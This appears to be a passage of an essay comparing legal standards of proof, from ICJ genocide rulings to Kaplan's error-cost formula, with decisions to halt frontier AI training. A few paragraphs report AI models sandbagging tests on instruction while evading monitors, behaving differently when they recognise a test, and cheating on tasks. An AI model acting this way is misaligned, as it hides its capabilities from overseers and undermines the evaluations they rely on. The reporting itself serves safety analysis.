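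OpenAI had stopped work while it was unsure how dangerous Astra was, but it resumed much of that work before it called the model Critical, because it now believed that its safeguards were good enough. It restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before the Critical finding, and released Astra on 3 September with restrictions on its advanced cyber abilities. A developer's decision to halt work can therefore depend on what a model can do, while its decision to resume can depend on how well it can contain the model.

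### Anthropic's precaution in 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a set of measures, called ASL-3, that make a model harder to steal and harder to misuse for catastrophic harm. Anthropic's previous model had not needed these measures, but the company prepared them because it expected that a later one might. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the measures in place, while stating that it had not yet determined whether the model required them.

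According to Anthropic, its policy at the time applied stricter measures if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it.

A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was confused about how a model that had reached the threshold differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had. The precautions are the same in both cases, but the company claims to know that the model has reached the threshold only in the first. Anthropic called its decision to treat Opus 4 this way provisional, so it could presumably drop the extra precautions if further tests showed that the model was well short of the threshold.

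Some later findings were more definite. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, finds that the model reached one weapons threshold but not another. A model can therefore need precautions against one danger but not a related one. Anthropic also assesses models by comparing them with earlier ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. Such a comparison saves work, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new one.

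These findings by Anthropic determined which protections a model needed, and none of them stopped training. In the same month as the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described one model released in two forms, with stronger safeguards on the form for general use. A developer can act on a doubt more easily when the result is a restriction rather than a halt.

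### The rule-out standard

Under a rule-out standard, precautions apply unless someone can show that the danger is absent. Anthropic's 2025 policy contained such a standard, and OpenAI's decision of 7 August followed the same logic.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If precautions require proof that the danger is more likely than not, the company can release the model without them. If the company must be 95% sure that the danger is absent, the precautions apply on the same evidence, because the tester is only 80% sure. People who want fewer precautions then have to find enough further evidence to bring the chance of danger down to 5%.

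The burden of proof thus falls on whoever says the system is safe. In *Pulp Mills* the ICJ would not infer such a burden from a treaty's precautionary approach, but Anthropic had written it into its policy. The rule also changes which side is hurt by missing evidence. When Serbia blacked out the minutes of its defence council, this hurt Bosnia, which had to prove its case. Under a rule-out standard, a developer that does not test its model, or will not show the results, must keep the precautions in place.

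"Sufficiently far below" has no number attached, and "cannot rule out" could describe a 6% chance or a 60% one. OpenAI's framework is less cautious than its August announcement. Under the framework, the company starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, which sounds closer to the balance of probabilities.

OpenAI also uses the idea on a much smaller scale, as it now monitors its models during training for signs of unauthorised behaviour. When the system raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The company can set a very low threshold for pausing because a mistaken pause may waste some hours of computing.

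The Astra card does not apply one approach throughout. OpenAI reached a separate conclusion for each kind of capability.

| Capability | Finding on Astra | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Working attacks on hardened software |
| Biology and chemistry | High, as a precaution | Scores above the indicative level on three of four tests |
| Biology and chemistry | Not Critical | Scores short of the indicative level on all four tests |
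| AI self-improvement | Below High | Included a score of 78% on a debugging test, short of the indicative level |

In biology, OpenAI treated Astra as High although studies in real laboratories might later show that it was not. It did not treat Astra as Critical, because the model had fallen short on every test for that level. One test involved predicting how mutations change a protein, and Astra scored 0.40 against an indicative threshold of 0.60. OpenAI chose that threshold after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that such thresholds are hard to set. Doubt was therefore enough to trigger the High precautions but not the Critical ones. One possible reason is that the High precautions added little burden, since OpenAI already had those safeguards in place.

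### How far the tests can be trusted

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR estimated about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating, and called none of these figures robust.

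If a treaty required a halt at 100 hours, two of METR's estimates would put the model below the limit and one would put it far above. Raising or lowering the standard of proof would not resolve this, because an inspector could be certain of what the model did in every run and still not know whether a successful cheat counts as completing the task. The treaty, or the rules made under it, would have to specify whether it does.

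Refusals cause a similar problem. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions on practical knowledge relevant to making biological weapons. It answered 63% correctly, below the indicative level of 80%, but it refused to answer many of the others. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Counting this way is cautious because a model that refuses may still know the answer, and someone may find a way to get the model to reveal it.

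Test scores can also be too high. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI retired a biology test after some unfinished versions of a model worked out from the name of a software setting that exactly one of the five options was right.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which OpenAI names as a limit on its tests of how well Astra respects restrictions. OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on purpose in some tests and to hide this from the systems monitoring it. Those systems missed most of the deliberate failures, and OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. These results make a low score less reassuring, although they do not establish that Astra holds back when nobody asks it to.

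A dangerous capability is therefore easier to prove than its absence. A successful break-in to a browser proves that a model can do it, but a model that fails may have lacked time, tools or good instructions, so OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do. If developers had to meet a strict standard to rule out danger, they could find it almost impossible, even for a harmless model. If the strict standard applied to proving danger instead, weak tests would be enough to let training continue.

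### Who decides and who checks

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. Outsiders test a model when OpenAI thinks the model warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. For Astra, they included Irregular, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had limited time and could not complete all its planned tests. The framework gives outside testers no power to overrule the company.

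A company that applies a rule-out standard to itself has to persuade only itself. The burden of proof means much less when the party that bears it is also the judge. A developer's finding that its model is dangerous, like a minister's admission in *Nicaragua*, deserves more trust than a finding that the model is safe, because the first delays a product and the second releases it. (The first is not wholly against its interest, since "too capable to release freely" is also good advertising.)

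A company's findings bind only that company. OpenAI's framework allows it to reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and remains more protective than the competitor. An international finding could apply to every developer, which would weaken this reason for reducing safeguards.

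Companies can also rewrite their own rules. In August OpenAI promised to revise its framework, so the version it applied to Astra may not govern its next finding. Some law now applies too, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remained the basis for its decisions.

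An international body would be more independent but would probably be slower and know less. OpenAI had the model, the test results and the staff who built the model, and it went from its first tests to a partial pause within days. The Gambia's case against Myanmar took seven years, although the Court ordered provisional measures within months.

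## Why graver charges are said to need stronger proof

OpenAI stopped some of its work on Astra because it could not rule out a danger. The International Court of Justice, by contrast, will not find that a state committed genocide unless its judges are fully convinced. The Court says it requires this much proof because the charge is exceptionally grave, but it has never explained why a graver charge should need stronger proof.

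Judges and scholars have suggested several reasons for requiring stronger proof of graver charges. A finding of genocide stigmatises a state, grave wrongs are rare, the finding has serious consequences, and the Court has authority to protect. People often treat these as a single reason, although any of them could be true without the others. For instance, a wrong can be shameful but common, and a finding can have serious consequences without shaming anyone.

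### Stigma

A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt partly because a conviction marks someone as a criminal. If a finding of genocide marks a state in much the same way, perhaps the state deserves similar protection.

This comparison has little support in law. In 2007 the Court said that a state's responsibility under the Genocide Convention is not criminal. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts rules of international law, did include a category of international crimes that states could commit, such as genocide, in its 1976 draft on state responsibility. But the category was controversial, and the Commission left it out of its final articles in 2001, which refer instead to "serious breaches" of the most fundamental rules.

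These objections are about the legal label, but stigma depends on what people think. In 2007 headline writers announced that the Court had "cleared" Serbia, as if it had been acquitted in a criminal trial. If Serbia had lost, it would have had trouble persuading them that it had not been convicted of a crime.

A better objection is that shame affects a state differently from a convict. A convict bears it himself and may also go to prison, while a state's shame falls on millions of people, most of whom did nothing wrong. That gives judges reason to be careful, but it also makes the shame easier to disown. A new government can blame an old one, as Belgrade did in 2005 when it attributed the Srebrenica killings to a fallen regime.

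A strict standard also shifts some of the stigma to the people whose claim fails. If the public believes that the Court cleared Serbia, survivors who spoke of genocide outside Srebrenica may seem to have exaggerated. Judges can limit this harm by explaining what they have not decided. In 1994 an English judge declined to find that a man had sexually abused his partner's daughter, in a case that later reached the House of Lords as *In re H. and Others (Minors)* (1996). He added that this was "far from saying that I am satisfied the child's complaints are untrue".

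Stigma is therefore a reason for caution about accusations, but it does not show that a state needs as much protection as a defendant who may go to prison. It is no reason for caution about a finding that shames nobody. For example, an engineer can close a bridge because it may be unsafe without saying that anyone built it badly.

Separating a danger from an accusation is not always so easy. In *S-B (Children)* (2009), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a baby boy whom either his mother or his father had injured. The trial judge had put the chances at 60% for the father and 40% for the mother. The Supreme Court called such percentages "positively unhelpful" and held that a judge need not decide which of a child's carers harmed him. A court can therefore protect the child without naming a culprit, but when only the parents could have done it, both remain under suspicion.

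### Improbability

Another argument is that grave wrongs are rare, so a court needs more evidence to believe that one happened. *In re H* is the usual starting point in English law. In that case, a girl had told the police that her mother's partner had abused her since she was seven or eight. A jury acquitted him of rape, but the local authority still wanted to take her three younger sisters into care, solely because of the alleged abuse. The judge was unimpressed by the man's evidence and thought there was a real possibility that the girl was telling the truth. But he was not sure to the "high standard" he thought the law required, so he refused the orders.

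When the case reached the House of Lords, Lord Nicholls held for the majority that the correct standard was the ordinary balance of probabilities. He accepted that a serious allegation generally needs stronger evidence, but only because serious wrongs are usually less likely. A stepfather is less likely to have raped his stepdaughter repeatedly than to have lost his temper once and slapped her. The judge should therefore start from a lower probability of rape, so she needs stronger evidence to reach the same standard.

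Suppose that before hearing the evidence, a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that one man slapped a child and a 10% chance that another man raped a child. In each case she then hears evidence that is five times as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false. Her estimate rises to 83% for the slap but only 36% for the rape, so on the balance of probabilities she finds only the slap proved. To find the rape proved, she would need evidence more than nine times as likely if the accusation were true as if it were false.

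If a court also raises the standard because grave wrongs are rare, it counts their rarity twice. A judge who initially thinks an accusation is 50% likely to be true, and must reach 95%, needs evidence that is 19 times as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false. If she starts at 10%, the evidence must be 171 times as likely. Rarity already accounts for that increase, so it cannot also justify a 95% standard.

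Many people misunderstood *In re H*, perhaps because Lord Nicholls had said that his approach gave much the same result as a higher standard. Maclean and Hall report in *The standard of proof in children cases* (2008) that after 1996 people generally accepted that serious allegations about children had to meet an enhanced standard. The Lords returned to the question in *In re B (Children)* (2008), after a judge could not decide whether alleged abuse had happened. The appellants wanted a lower standard, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Important House of Lords Case on Standard of Proof in Care Proceedings* (2008), but the Lords unanimously kept the balance of probabilities.

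Lady Hale also announced "loud and clear" that the standard was the simple balance of probabilities, "neither more nor less", however serious the allegation or its consequences (quoted in Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities*, 2008). She saw "no logical or necessary connection between seriousness and probability". Drink-driving, for example, is serious and fairly common, while a driver who blames a scratch on a falling satellite is making a trivial claim that is almost certainly false.

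When a grave charge alleges something rare, the other explanation for the evidence may be rare too. If the girl in *In re H* was not telling the truth, she had invented years of abuse and repeated the story to the police and a jury. A judge who considers how seldom stepfathers commit rape should also consider how seldom children invent such a story and keep repeating it.

When the International Court of Justice considered genocidal intent in Bosnia's case, it had already found massive killings of civilians. The relevant comparison was therefore with other armies that massacre civilians, not with all states, few of which commit genocide in any year. Genocidal intent must be much more common among such armies than among armies in general. A judge may still believe that armies that massacre civilians more often want to expel a group than to destroy it. If so, she should start with a lower probability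 of genocidal intent, but she can do that under any standard of proof.

Rarity matters in the same way when a finding accuses nobody. Few bridges collapse, so an engineer should be suspicious of a single alarming gauge reading. But if this bridge has visible cracks, or nobody has built one like it before, she learns little from how rarely other bridges collapse.

### Consequences

The idea that serious consequences call for care is associated with the High Court of Australia's *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938). A husband seeking a divorce had to prove that his wife had committed adultery with a young bank clerk, who had driven her back to her hotel after a dance. He relied on confessions that the wife and the clerk had supposedly made, mostly to a private inquiry agent and a young woman who had volunteered to help the husband. The wife and the clerk denied the adultery. The trial judge said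 that in an ordinary civil case he might well have thought the probabilities were in the husband's favour, but he was not satisfied beyond reasonable doubt. The husband appealed and lost.

Justice Dixon thought that proving adultery did not require the criminal standard, and he rejected a third standard between the criminal and civil ones. But he wrote that a judge must actually be persuaded of a fact, and cannot find it by "a mere mechanical comparison of probabilities". In his view, the seriousness of an allegation, its inherent unlikelihood and the gravity of the consequences all affect whether a judge should be persuaded. Evidence strong enough to show which of two dates something happened on may not be strong enough to prove that someone did something gravely immoral.

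Dixon could mean that a judge should be surer when the consequences are serious, which is hard to distinguish from a higher standard. Or he could mean that she needs better evidence, since he warned against relying on "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences". A judge can insist on a thorough investigation because a lot depends on the answer, and still decide on the balance of probabilities. On this second reading, *Briginshaw* is a sensible rule about taking care that leaves the standard of proof unchanged.

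Australian courts still follow *Briginshaw*, even for accusations of war crimes. *Roberts-Smith v Fairfax Media Publications Pty Limited (Appeal)*, a commentary on a 2025 defamation appeal, describes how the court kept the civil standard of proof but required suitable rigour.

Raising the standard itself because of the consequences creates a further problem, since a mistake in either direction can be serious. James Munby, the local authority's barrister in *In re H*, complained of the "bizarre result" that the worse the alleged abuse was, the more danger the child might be in and the harder it would be for the authority to protect her. A court that considers the consequences only for the accused will always have a reason to require more proof.

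At the International Court of Justice, this reason adds little to the one about stigma. The Court can also order a state to pay compensation for wrongs other than genocide, as it ordered Uganda to pay Congo, so the main extra consequence of a finding of genocide is disgrace.

*Briginshaw* also suggests that a court can demand stronger proof for the grave part of a case than for the rest. Dixon quoted an English judge who said that fraud must be clearly proved, but that a court could draw reasonable inferences about when it had begun. *Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional Gravity* points out that the International Court of Justice has required fully conclusive evidence of every element of genocide. There is a case for holding attribution to that standard, since nobody can condemn a state for a massacre that was not its own act. It is less clear why every supporting fact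 should need to be as certain.

Consequences still matter when a finding accuses nobody. For example, closing a bridge may cut off a village from its hospital. But when the finding concerns a future danger, a graver harm may be a reason to require less certainty. The Children Act 1989 allowed a court to make a care order if a child was "likely" to suffer significant harm. Lord Nicholls compared this to a walker asking whether it is likely to rain on Kinder Scout, a hill in the north of England. The walker wants to know whether there is a real risk of rain. He held that "likely" in the Act meant a possibility that nobody could sensibly ignore, given how grave the feared harm was. The UK Supreme Court later added that the chance needed to justify immediate action is smaller when a child might be killed than when a child might miss school.

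The facts behind such a prediction still have to be proved on the balance of probabilities. The local authority therefore lost *In re H* by three votes to two. The judge had thought the eldest girl might well be telling the truth, but his suspicion could not support a prediction about her sisters. Lord Browne-Wilkinson objected in his dissent that people often have to predict danger from unproven reports. He gave the example of officials in 1940 who might be unable to prove any one sighting of enemy bombers, though the sightings together could justify an air-raid warning. In 2008 Lord Hoffmann accepted that this reasoning might be prudent for air raids, but not for deciding whether to take children from their parents.

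This difference makes sense because an unnecessary air-raid warning sends people to a shelter for an hour, whereas an unnecessary care order may break up a family. The Children Act similarly lets the police remove a child in an emergency if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that she would otherwise be likely to suffer harm, but requires proven facts before a court makes a care order. Judges still disagree about how small a risk is enough for an order. The UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2013) reports a dissent from a later care order on the ground that psychological harm was only a possibility.

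### The Court's own authority

The International Court of Justice has no police and can hear a case only with the consent of the states involved. Several states joined the Genocide Convention only on condition that no other state could bring a case against them under it without their agreement. If the Court condemned states on weak evidence, more of them might refuse its jurisdiction.

This would explain why, as Bills found, the judges are most cautious when a case threatens important interests of the states before them. It is a weaker justification for the rule, because the Court could also lose authority by failing to condemn a genocide that most of the world considers obvious. There is little evidence about whether that would damage the Court more than driving accused states away. The Gambia and South Africa brought genocide cases despite the strict standard applied in 2007, but their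 decisions to sue don't show how accused states would react to a lower one.

Farnelli cites a less flattering possible explanation from the scholar Mojtaba Kazazi, who thought international tribunals liked proof beyond reasonable doubt because it saved them the trouble of looking for another standard.

A body that accuses nobody also has to keep people's trust. People stop listening to a weather service that keeps warning of storms that never arrive, and also to one that fails to warn of a hurricane. The service needs to be accurate and honest about how sure it is. It has reason to require strict proof before a warning only if it loses more trust from false alarms than from missed storms.

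### Whether to keep the rule

In *Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional Gravity* (2023), Bills objects that the Court concentrated on how a finding of genocide would affect the accused state and did not explain how it had weighed the other interests at stake. Writing while The Gambia's case was still pending, she warns that the Court's strictness might make it hard to enforce the rules against the worst wrongs.

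The Gambia's victory in 2026 shows that an accuser can meet the standard, so that part of her warning now carries less weight, but her complaint about the missing explanation still holds. The Court reaffirmed the standard that year, although Judge Charlesworth had invited it to reconsider.

Farnelli defends the Court's practice of varying its standard with the gravity of the charge. He argues that any court with the power to assess evidence must also be able to decide how much is enough, and that this flexibility fits general principles of procedure. This is a good argument that the Court may choose a strict standard for genocide, but it doesn't show that the Court should choose one.

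A better defence of the strict standard is that a finding of genocide is above all a condemnation of the state, and a condemnation, as Kinsch pointed out, loses force if the judges had doubts. The Court can also order provisional measures on a prima facie case, and states must try to prevent genocide as soon as they learn of a serious risk. If threatened people can get protection on weaker evidence, a strict standard for the final condemnation does them less harm.

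This defence is weakest for the duty to prevent genocide. The Court held in 2007 that a state breaches this duty only if genocide takes place, and it required fully conclusive evidence of the genocide. Bosnia could therefore win on prevention only for Srebrenica. Elsewhere, the Court was not fully convinced that the killers meant to destroy the group, so it could not hold Serbia responsible even for failing to act on a serious risk.

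## Setting a standard of proof by the cost of errors

The reasons for requiring more proof of a graver charge do not determine how much more to require. One way to decide is to compare the harm that each kind of mistake would do. In a 1968 article on decision theory and fact-finding, the American law professor John Kaplan applied this idea to trials and derived a formula for the standard of proof. The formula applies equally well to a finding that accuses nobody.

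### Kaplan's formula

Ligertwood sets out the derivation in *The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976). A jury can err by convicting an innocent person or by acquitting a guilty one. If the jurors think there is a 70% chance that the accused is guilty, a conviction has a 30% chance of being a mistake and an acquittal has a 70% chance. They should multiply each chance by the harm that the mistake would do, and choose the verdict with the smaller result.

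A body that can halt AI training faces the same choice. A false positive is a needless halt, in which training stops although the danger was not there. A false negative is a missed danger, in which training continues although the danger was there. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous, and C the cost of each mistake. Halting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false positive), and continuing has an expected cost of p × C(false negative). Halting is better when

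p × C(false negative) > (1 − p) × C(false positive),

which rearranges to

p > C(false positive) / [C(false positive) + C(false negative)].

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the standard is 50%, the balance of probabilities. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the standard is 10/11, or about 91%. If a missed danger is ten times as bad as a needless halt, the standard is 1/11, or about 9%.

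Each of these costs is the difference between the outcome of a mistake and the outcome of the correct decision. The cost of a needless halt is what people lose when a safe system stops training instead of continuing. The cost of a missed danger is the harm that a halt would have prevented, minus any good the dangerous system would have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* notes that the simplest version of the rule counts only the costs of mistakes, not the benefits of correct decisions. Measuring costs as differences includes both.

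Only the ratio of the costs of the two errors affects the standard. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, uses this to criticise the usual defence of the criminal standard, which is that the stakes are high. High stakes also make it worse to acquit a guilty person, and if both errors become worse by the same factor, the standard stays the same. The same criticism applies to a standard that rises with the gravity of the charge. To defend it, a court would have to argue that gravity makes a false condemnation worse by a larger factor than it makes a failure to condemn. If "fully conclusive" means a 95% probability, the International Court of Justice is treating a false finding of genocide as 19 times as bad as a missed one.

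### Counting confirmations

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 2% of large training runs produce a system with a dangerous capability. Inspectors have a test that detects 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. In 1,000 runs there are 20 dangerous systems and 980 safe ones, so the test flags 16 dangerous systems and 98 safe ones. A flagged system therefore has a 14% chance of being dangerous (16 out of 114). The chance is this low because safe systems are so common that the 10% wrongly flagged outnumber all the dangerous ones.

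The inspectors then give the flagged systems a second test, as accurate as the first and independent of it. It flags about 13 of the 16 dangerous systems and 10 of the 98 safe ones. A system with two positive results has about a 57% chance of being dangerous, and one with three has about a 91% chance.

| Positive tests required for a halt | Chance that a halted system is dangerous | Dangerous systems halted | Safe systems halted | Dangerous systems missed |
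|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 14% | 16 | 98 | 4 |
| Two | 57% | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| Three | 91% | 10 | 1 | 10 |

A 9% standard requires one positive result, the balance of probabilities requires two, and the standard based on Blackstone's ratio requires three. In practice, the choice of standard therefore determines how many independent positive results the inspectors wait for. If they wait for three, they stop only one safe system but let half of the 20 dangerous ones continue. A 95% standard would require a fourth positive result, and they would then let 12 dangerous systems continue.

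In the last row of the table, the inspectors miss ten dangerous systems for every safe one they halt, which matches Blackstone's ratio only by coincidence. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) explains that a 91% standard can lead to any ratio of mistakes, depending on how accurate the decisions are and how many of the accused are guilty. If half of the 1,000 systems were dangerous, two positive results would be enough to pass 91%. The inspectors would then halt 5 safe systems and miss 180 dangerous ones, a ratio of 36 to one. Setting a standard of proof in a treaty therefore does not determine how many mistakes of each kind inspectors will make.

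### Tests that share a flaw

Three positive results are this convincing only if the tests are independent, and they may not be, just as several reports may come from a single source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two security cameras pointed at the same spot. A stranger who looks like the accused will probably appear on both.

Tests of AI systems can share a weakness in the same way. Suppose that when the first test wrongly flags a safe system, the second has a 50% chance of wrongly flagging it too, instead of 10%, perhaps because both tests count memorised answers as skill. After two positive results, the chance that the system is dangerous is then 21% instead of 57%. A third positive from a test with the same weakness raises it to 29%. The inspectors would need five positive results, instead of two, to reach the balance of probabilities.

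Shared flaws also make clean results less reassuring. If each test misses 20% of dangerous systems and the tests are independent, a dangerous system would pass all three only 0.8% of the time. If all three miss the same systems, perhaps because those systems recognise a test and hold back, it would pass all three 20% of the time. A standard that requires three confirmations therefore gives little assurance unless someone has checked how the tests differ.

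### Guesses about costs and starting odds

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows the costs. Even for criminal trials, people have debated for centuries without agreeing on how many guilty people should go free to spare one innocent person. *n Guilty Men* (Volokh, 1997) collects their proposals. The English judge Matthew Hale would let five guilty people escape to save one innocent person from execution, and John Fortescue, an earlier chief justice, would let 20 escape. Benjamin Franklin preferred 100 and the medieval philosopher Maimonides 1,000. Otto von Bismarck supposedly held the opposite view, that it was better for ten innocent men to suffer than for one guilty man to escape. Jeremy Bentham complained that writers were bidding for applause as if at an auction.

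The formula converts Hale's ratio to a standard of 83%, Fortescue's to 95% and Franklin's to 99%. Bismarck's becomes 9%, the same standard as when missing a danger is ten times as bad as halting needlessly. His ratio is appalling as a rule for punishing people, but most people accept something like it for smoke alarms. James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge, wrote in response to Blackstone's maxim that "everything depends on what the guilty men have been doing". Laudan (2008), in *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice*, similarly wants to compare an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted with the risk of becoming the victim of someone wrongly acquitted.

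Any standard of proof implies a judgment about how bad one kind of error is compared with the other, even if no one states it. Someone who requires 95% certainty before a halt is treating a needless halt as 19 times as bad as a missed danger, and should be able to defend that figure.

A rough estimate of how much worse one error is than the other is often good enough. In the invented example, one positive result justifies a halt if a missed danger is more than about six times as bad as a needless halt. Two people who put the ratio at 10 and 40 would therefore both halt. They would need to settle their disagreement only if one estimate were above six and the other below.

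The starting probability is also a guess, and it matters about as much. If only 0.2% of runs were dangerous instead of 2%, two positive results would give an 11% chance of danger and three would give 51%. A tenfold disagreement about how common dangerous systems are therefore changes the result roughly as much as one more positive test. Kaplow argues that an authority regulating future conduct would do harm if it ignored such starting probabilities just because they make people uneasy. A doctor who ignored how rare a disease is, for example, would treat many healthy patients.

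Ligertwood raises a different objection, about fairness. He imagines an unemployed man with a bad record and no family to support, charged with one of many recent burglaries. If the man committed them all, acquitting him would do great harm, while convicting him might seem to do little harm even if he is innocent. A jury that applied the formula to him individually could convict on slight evidence, which the law has never allowed.

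Lawmakers can avoid this by fixing the ratio in advance for a whole class of cases. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held that the standard of proof "necessarily must be calibrated in advance". The same precaution makes sense for AI. If inspectors estimated the costs afresh each time, they could stop a small, unpopular developer on weaker evidence than a large one, because stopping it would seem to matter less.

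### When the possible loss is enormous

The formula sets a very low standard of proof when a missed danger could be a catastrophe. If a missed danger is a million times as bad as a needless halt, inspectors must halt a run when the probability of danger is above about one in a million. In the invented example, they would have to stop every run without testing anything, because the starting probability is 2%. The same would be true if a missed danger were only 50 times as bad. If it were 5,000 times as bad, even a system that passed three independent tests would have to be stopped, because its chance of being dangerous, about 0.02%, would still be too high.

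Economists face the same problem in planning for climate change. Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that uncertainty about extreme warming can make the expected loss unlimited under certain assumptions. The recommended policy then depends mostly on where the economist caps the worst possible loss. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong rule of precaution forbids every option, because every option carries risks, including doing nothing. He still favours special precautions against catastrophe, provided that regulators also count what the precautions cost.

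Sunstein's objection fits the formula, since a needless halt can also do great harm. If a safe system would have helped to cure a common disease, more people die with each year of delay. The standard of proof approaches zero only if the loss from a missed danger is vastly larger than the loss from halting.

A missed danger is also less bad, on average, than a catastrophe. Suppose that one dangerous system in 100 would cause a catastrophe if its training continued, and that a halt would prevent only half of those catastrophes, because in the other cases another developer would build the same thing. A missed danger is then, on average, one 200th as bad as a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is 2,000 times as bad as a needless halt, a missed danger is ten times as bad as a needless halt, and the standard is 9% again.

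These corrections do not solve the problem for someone who thinks the catastrophe could be human extinction and considers that as bad as billions of needless halts. She would still halt training unless the chance of danger were far below one in a million, and no tests are likely to show that it is. With the invented test, a system would need seven independent passes in a row to bring its chance of being dangerous below one in a million, and a safe system would fail at least one of the seven about half the time. If there is even one chance in 1,000 that all the tests share a blind spot, no number of passes can bring the chance of danger below about one in 50,000.

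A standard this low is therefore in effect a ban on training, because the evidence about a particular system would hardly ever change the result. That might be the right policy, but its supporters should defend it as a ban.

### How a standard changes behaviour

Kaplow objects to basing standards only on how likely the accused is to be guilty. When a court judges past conduct, the harm has already happened, so in his view the finding matters mainly because other people adjust their behaviour to it. A lower standard deters more of the harmful acts but also discourages harmless ones that look similar. The best standard depends on the size of these two effects, and the probability that a particular defendant is guilty does not measure either of them.

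A stricter standard of proof can lead to more false findings against innocent people. If it weakens deterrence, more people commit harmful acts and the authorities open more investigations, each of which may lead to the wrong person.

This argument applies well to a breach finding, such as a finding that a developer hid a training run. If honest developers can easily prove that they hid nothing, and a credible threat of punishment would deter dishonest ones, a low standard would do a lot of good and little harm. But if honest developers often have gaps in their records, the same standard might discourage useful work. In both cases, these effects matter as well as how likely it is that this developer broke the rule.

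Kaplow treats the regulation of future conduct differently. When an agency decides whether to approve a drug or a merger, its decision directly allows or prevents the harm, so the probability of harm matters. He weighs the numbers of harmful and harmless applicants, how well the evidence separates them, and how much people gain when the agency stops a harmful one or lose when it stops a harmless one. Together, these give another form of the error-cost formula. He concludes that the probability of harm required to stop an activity can be very low when the activity could do great harm. For example, an examiner should be surer that a driver is safe before letting him carry hazardous substances than before giving him an ordinary licence.

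A trigger finding is a decision of this second kind, because it stops a system that might do harm later. But developers would know the rule in advance and react to it. Kaplow calls such cases mixed, and would count the effects on behaviour together with the direct effects. If developers learned to prepare their systems for the test, it might detect only 40% of dangerous ones instead of 80%. A system that tested positive once would then have a 7.5% chance of being dangerous, which no longer meets a 9% standard, and the test would miss 12 of the 20 dangerous systems. The rule might instead encourage developers to build safer systems, which would lower the starting probability. Either way, inspectors would have to keep updating figures they estimated before the rule existed.

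Kaplow also sees a case for a strict standard where governments might use the courts against their opponents. A state could similarly seek a halt to hold back a rival's AI industry. The formula accounts for this only if its users include deliberate false alarms when they estimate how often a positive result is wrong.

### Delay and reversibility

The formula compares halting now with continuing, but an inspector can often run another test first. Suppose a needless halt does one unit of harm and a missed danger does ten. If inspectors halt after one positive result, their mistakes in 1,000 runs do 138 units of harm, 98 from needless halts and 40 from missed dangers. If they wait for a second positive result, the total falls to 82 units, because they avoid 88 needless halts and miss only about three more dangerous systems. Waiting is therefore better if it does no harm itself, even though the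 probability of danger after one positive result is already above the 9% standard.

If training continues during the second test, the system could do harm in the meantime. An inspector could pause training until the test is done. A system that then passes has a 3.5% chance of being dangerous, below the 9% standard, so training can resume. A developer loses much less from a short pause than from a long halt, but the formula does not automatically allow weaker evidence for a short pause. If the danger is spread evenly over time, a week's pause also prevents only a week's worth of harm, so the developer's loss and the harm prevented shrink in proportion and the standard stays the same. A lower standard makes sense when a single week of further training could lead to lasting damage, for example because someone might steal the system and keep it.

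Courts have less room for compromise than inspectors do. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, a teaching handout on Kaplan's article, lists as one difficulty that a court can't find someone partly liable in proportion to the evidence. An inspector can slow a training run, restrict access to the system, or stop only part of the work.

It also matters whether a mistake can be undone when new evidence appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model of the case against Sally Clark, an Englishwoman tried for murdering her two sons. In the model, the probability of her guilt was 70% on the trial evidence. New evidence at the appeal stage that one of the boys had been ill reduced it to less than 0.5%. One new fact can change a probability that much when the evidence is incomplete. A developer can resume training after a mistaken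 halt, though it can't recover the lost time, whereas the harm from some missed dangers would be permanent. This makes missing a danger worse relative to halting needlessly, and so lowers the standard of proof for a halt.

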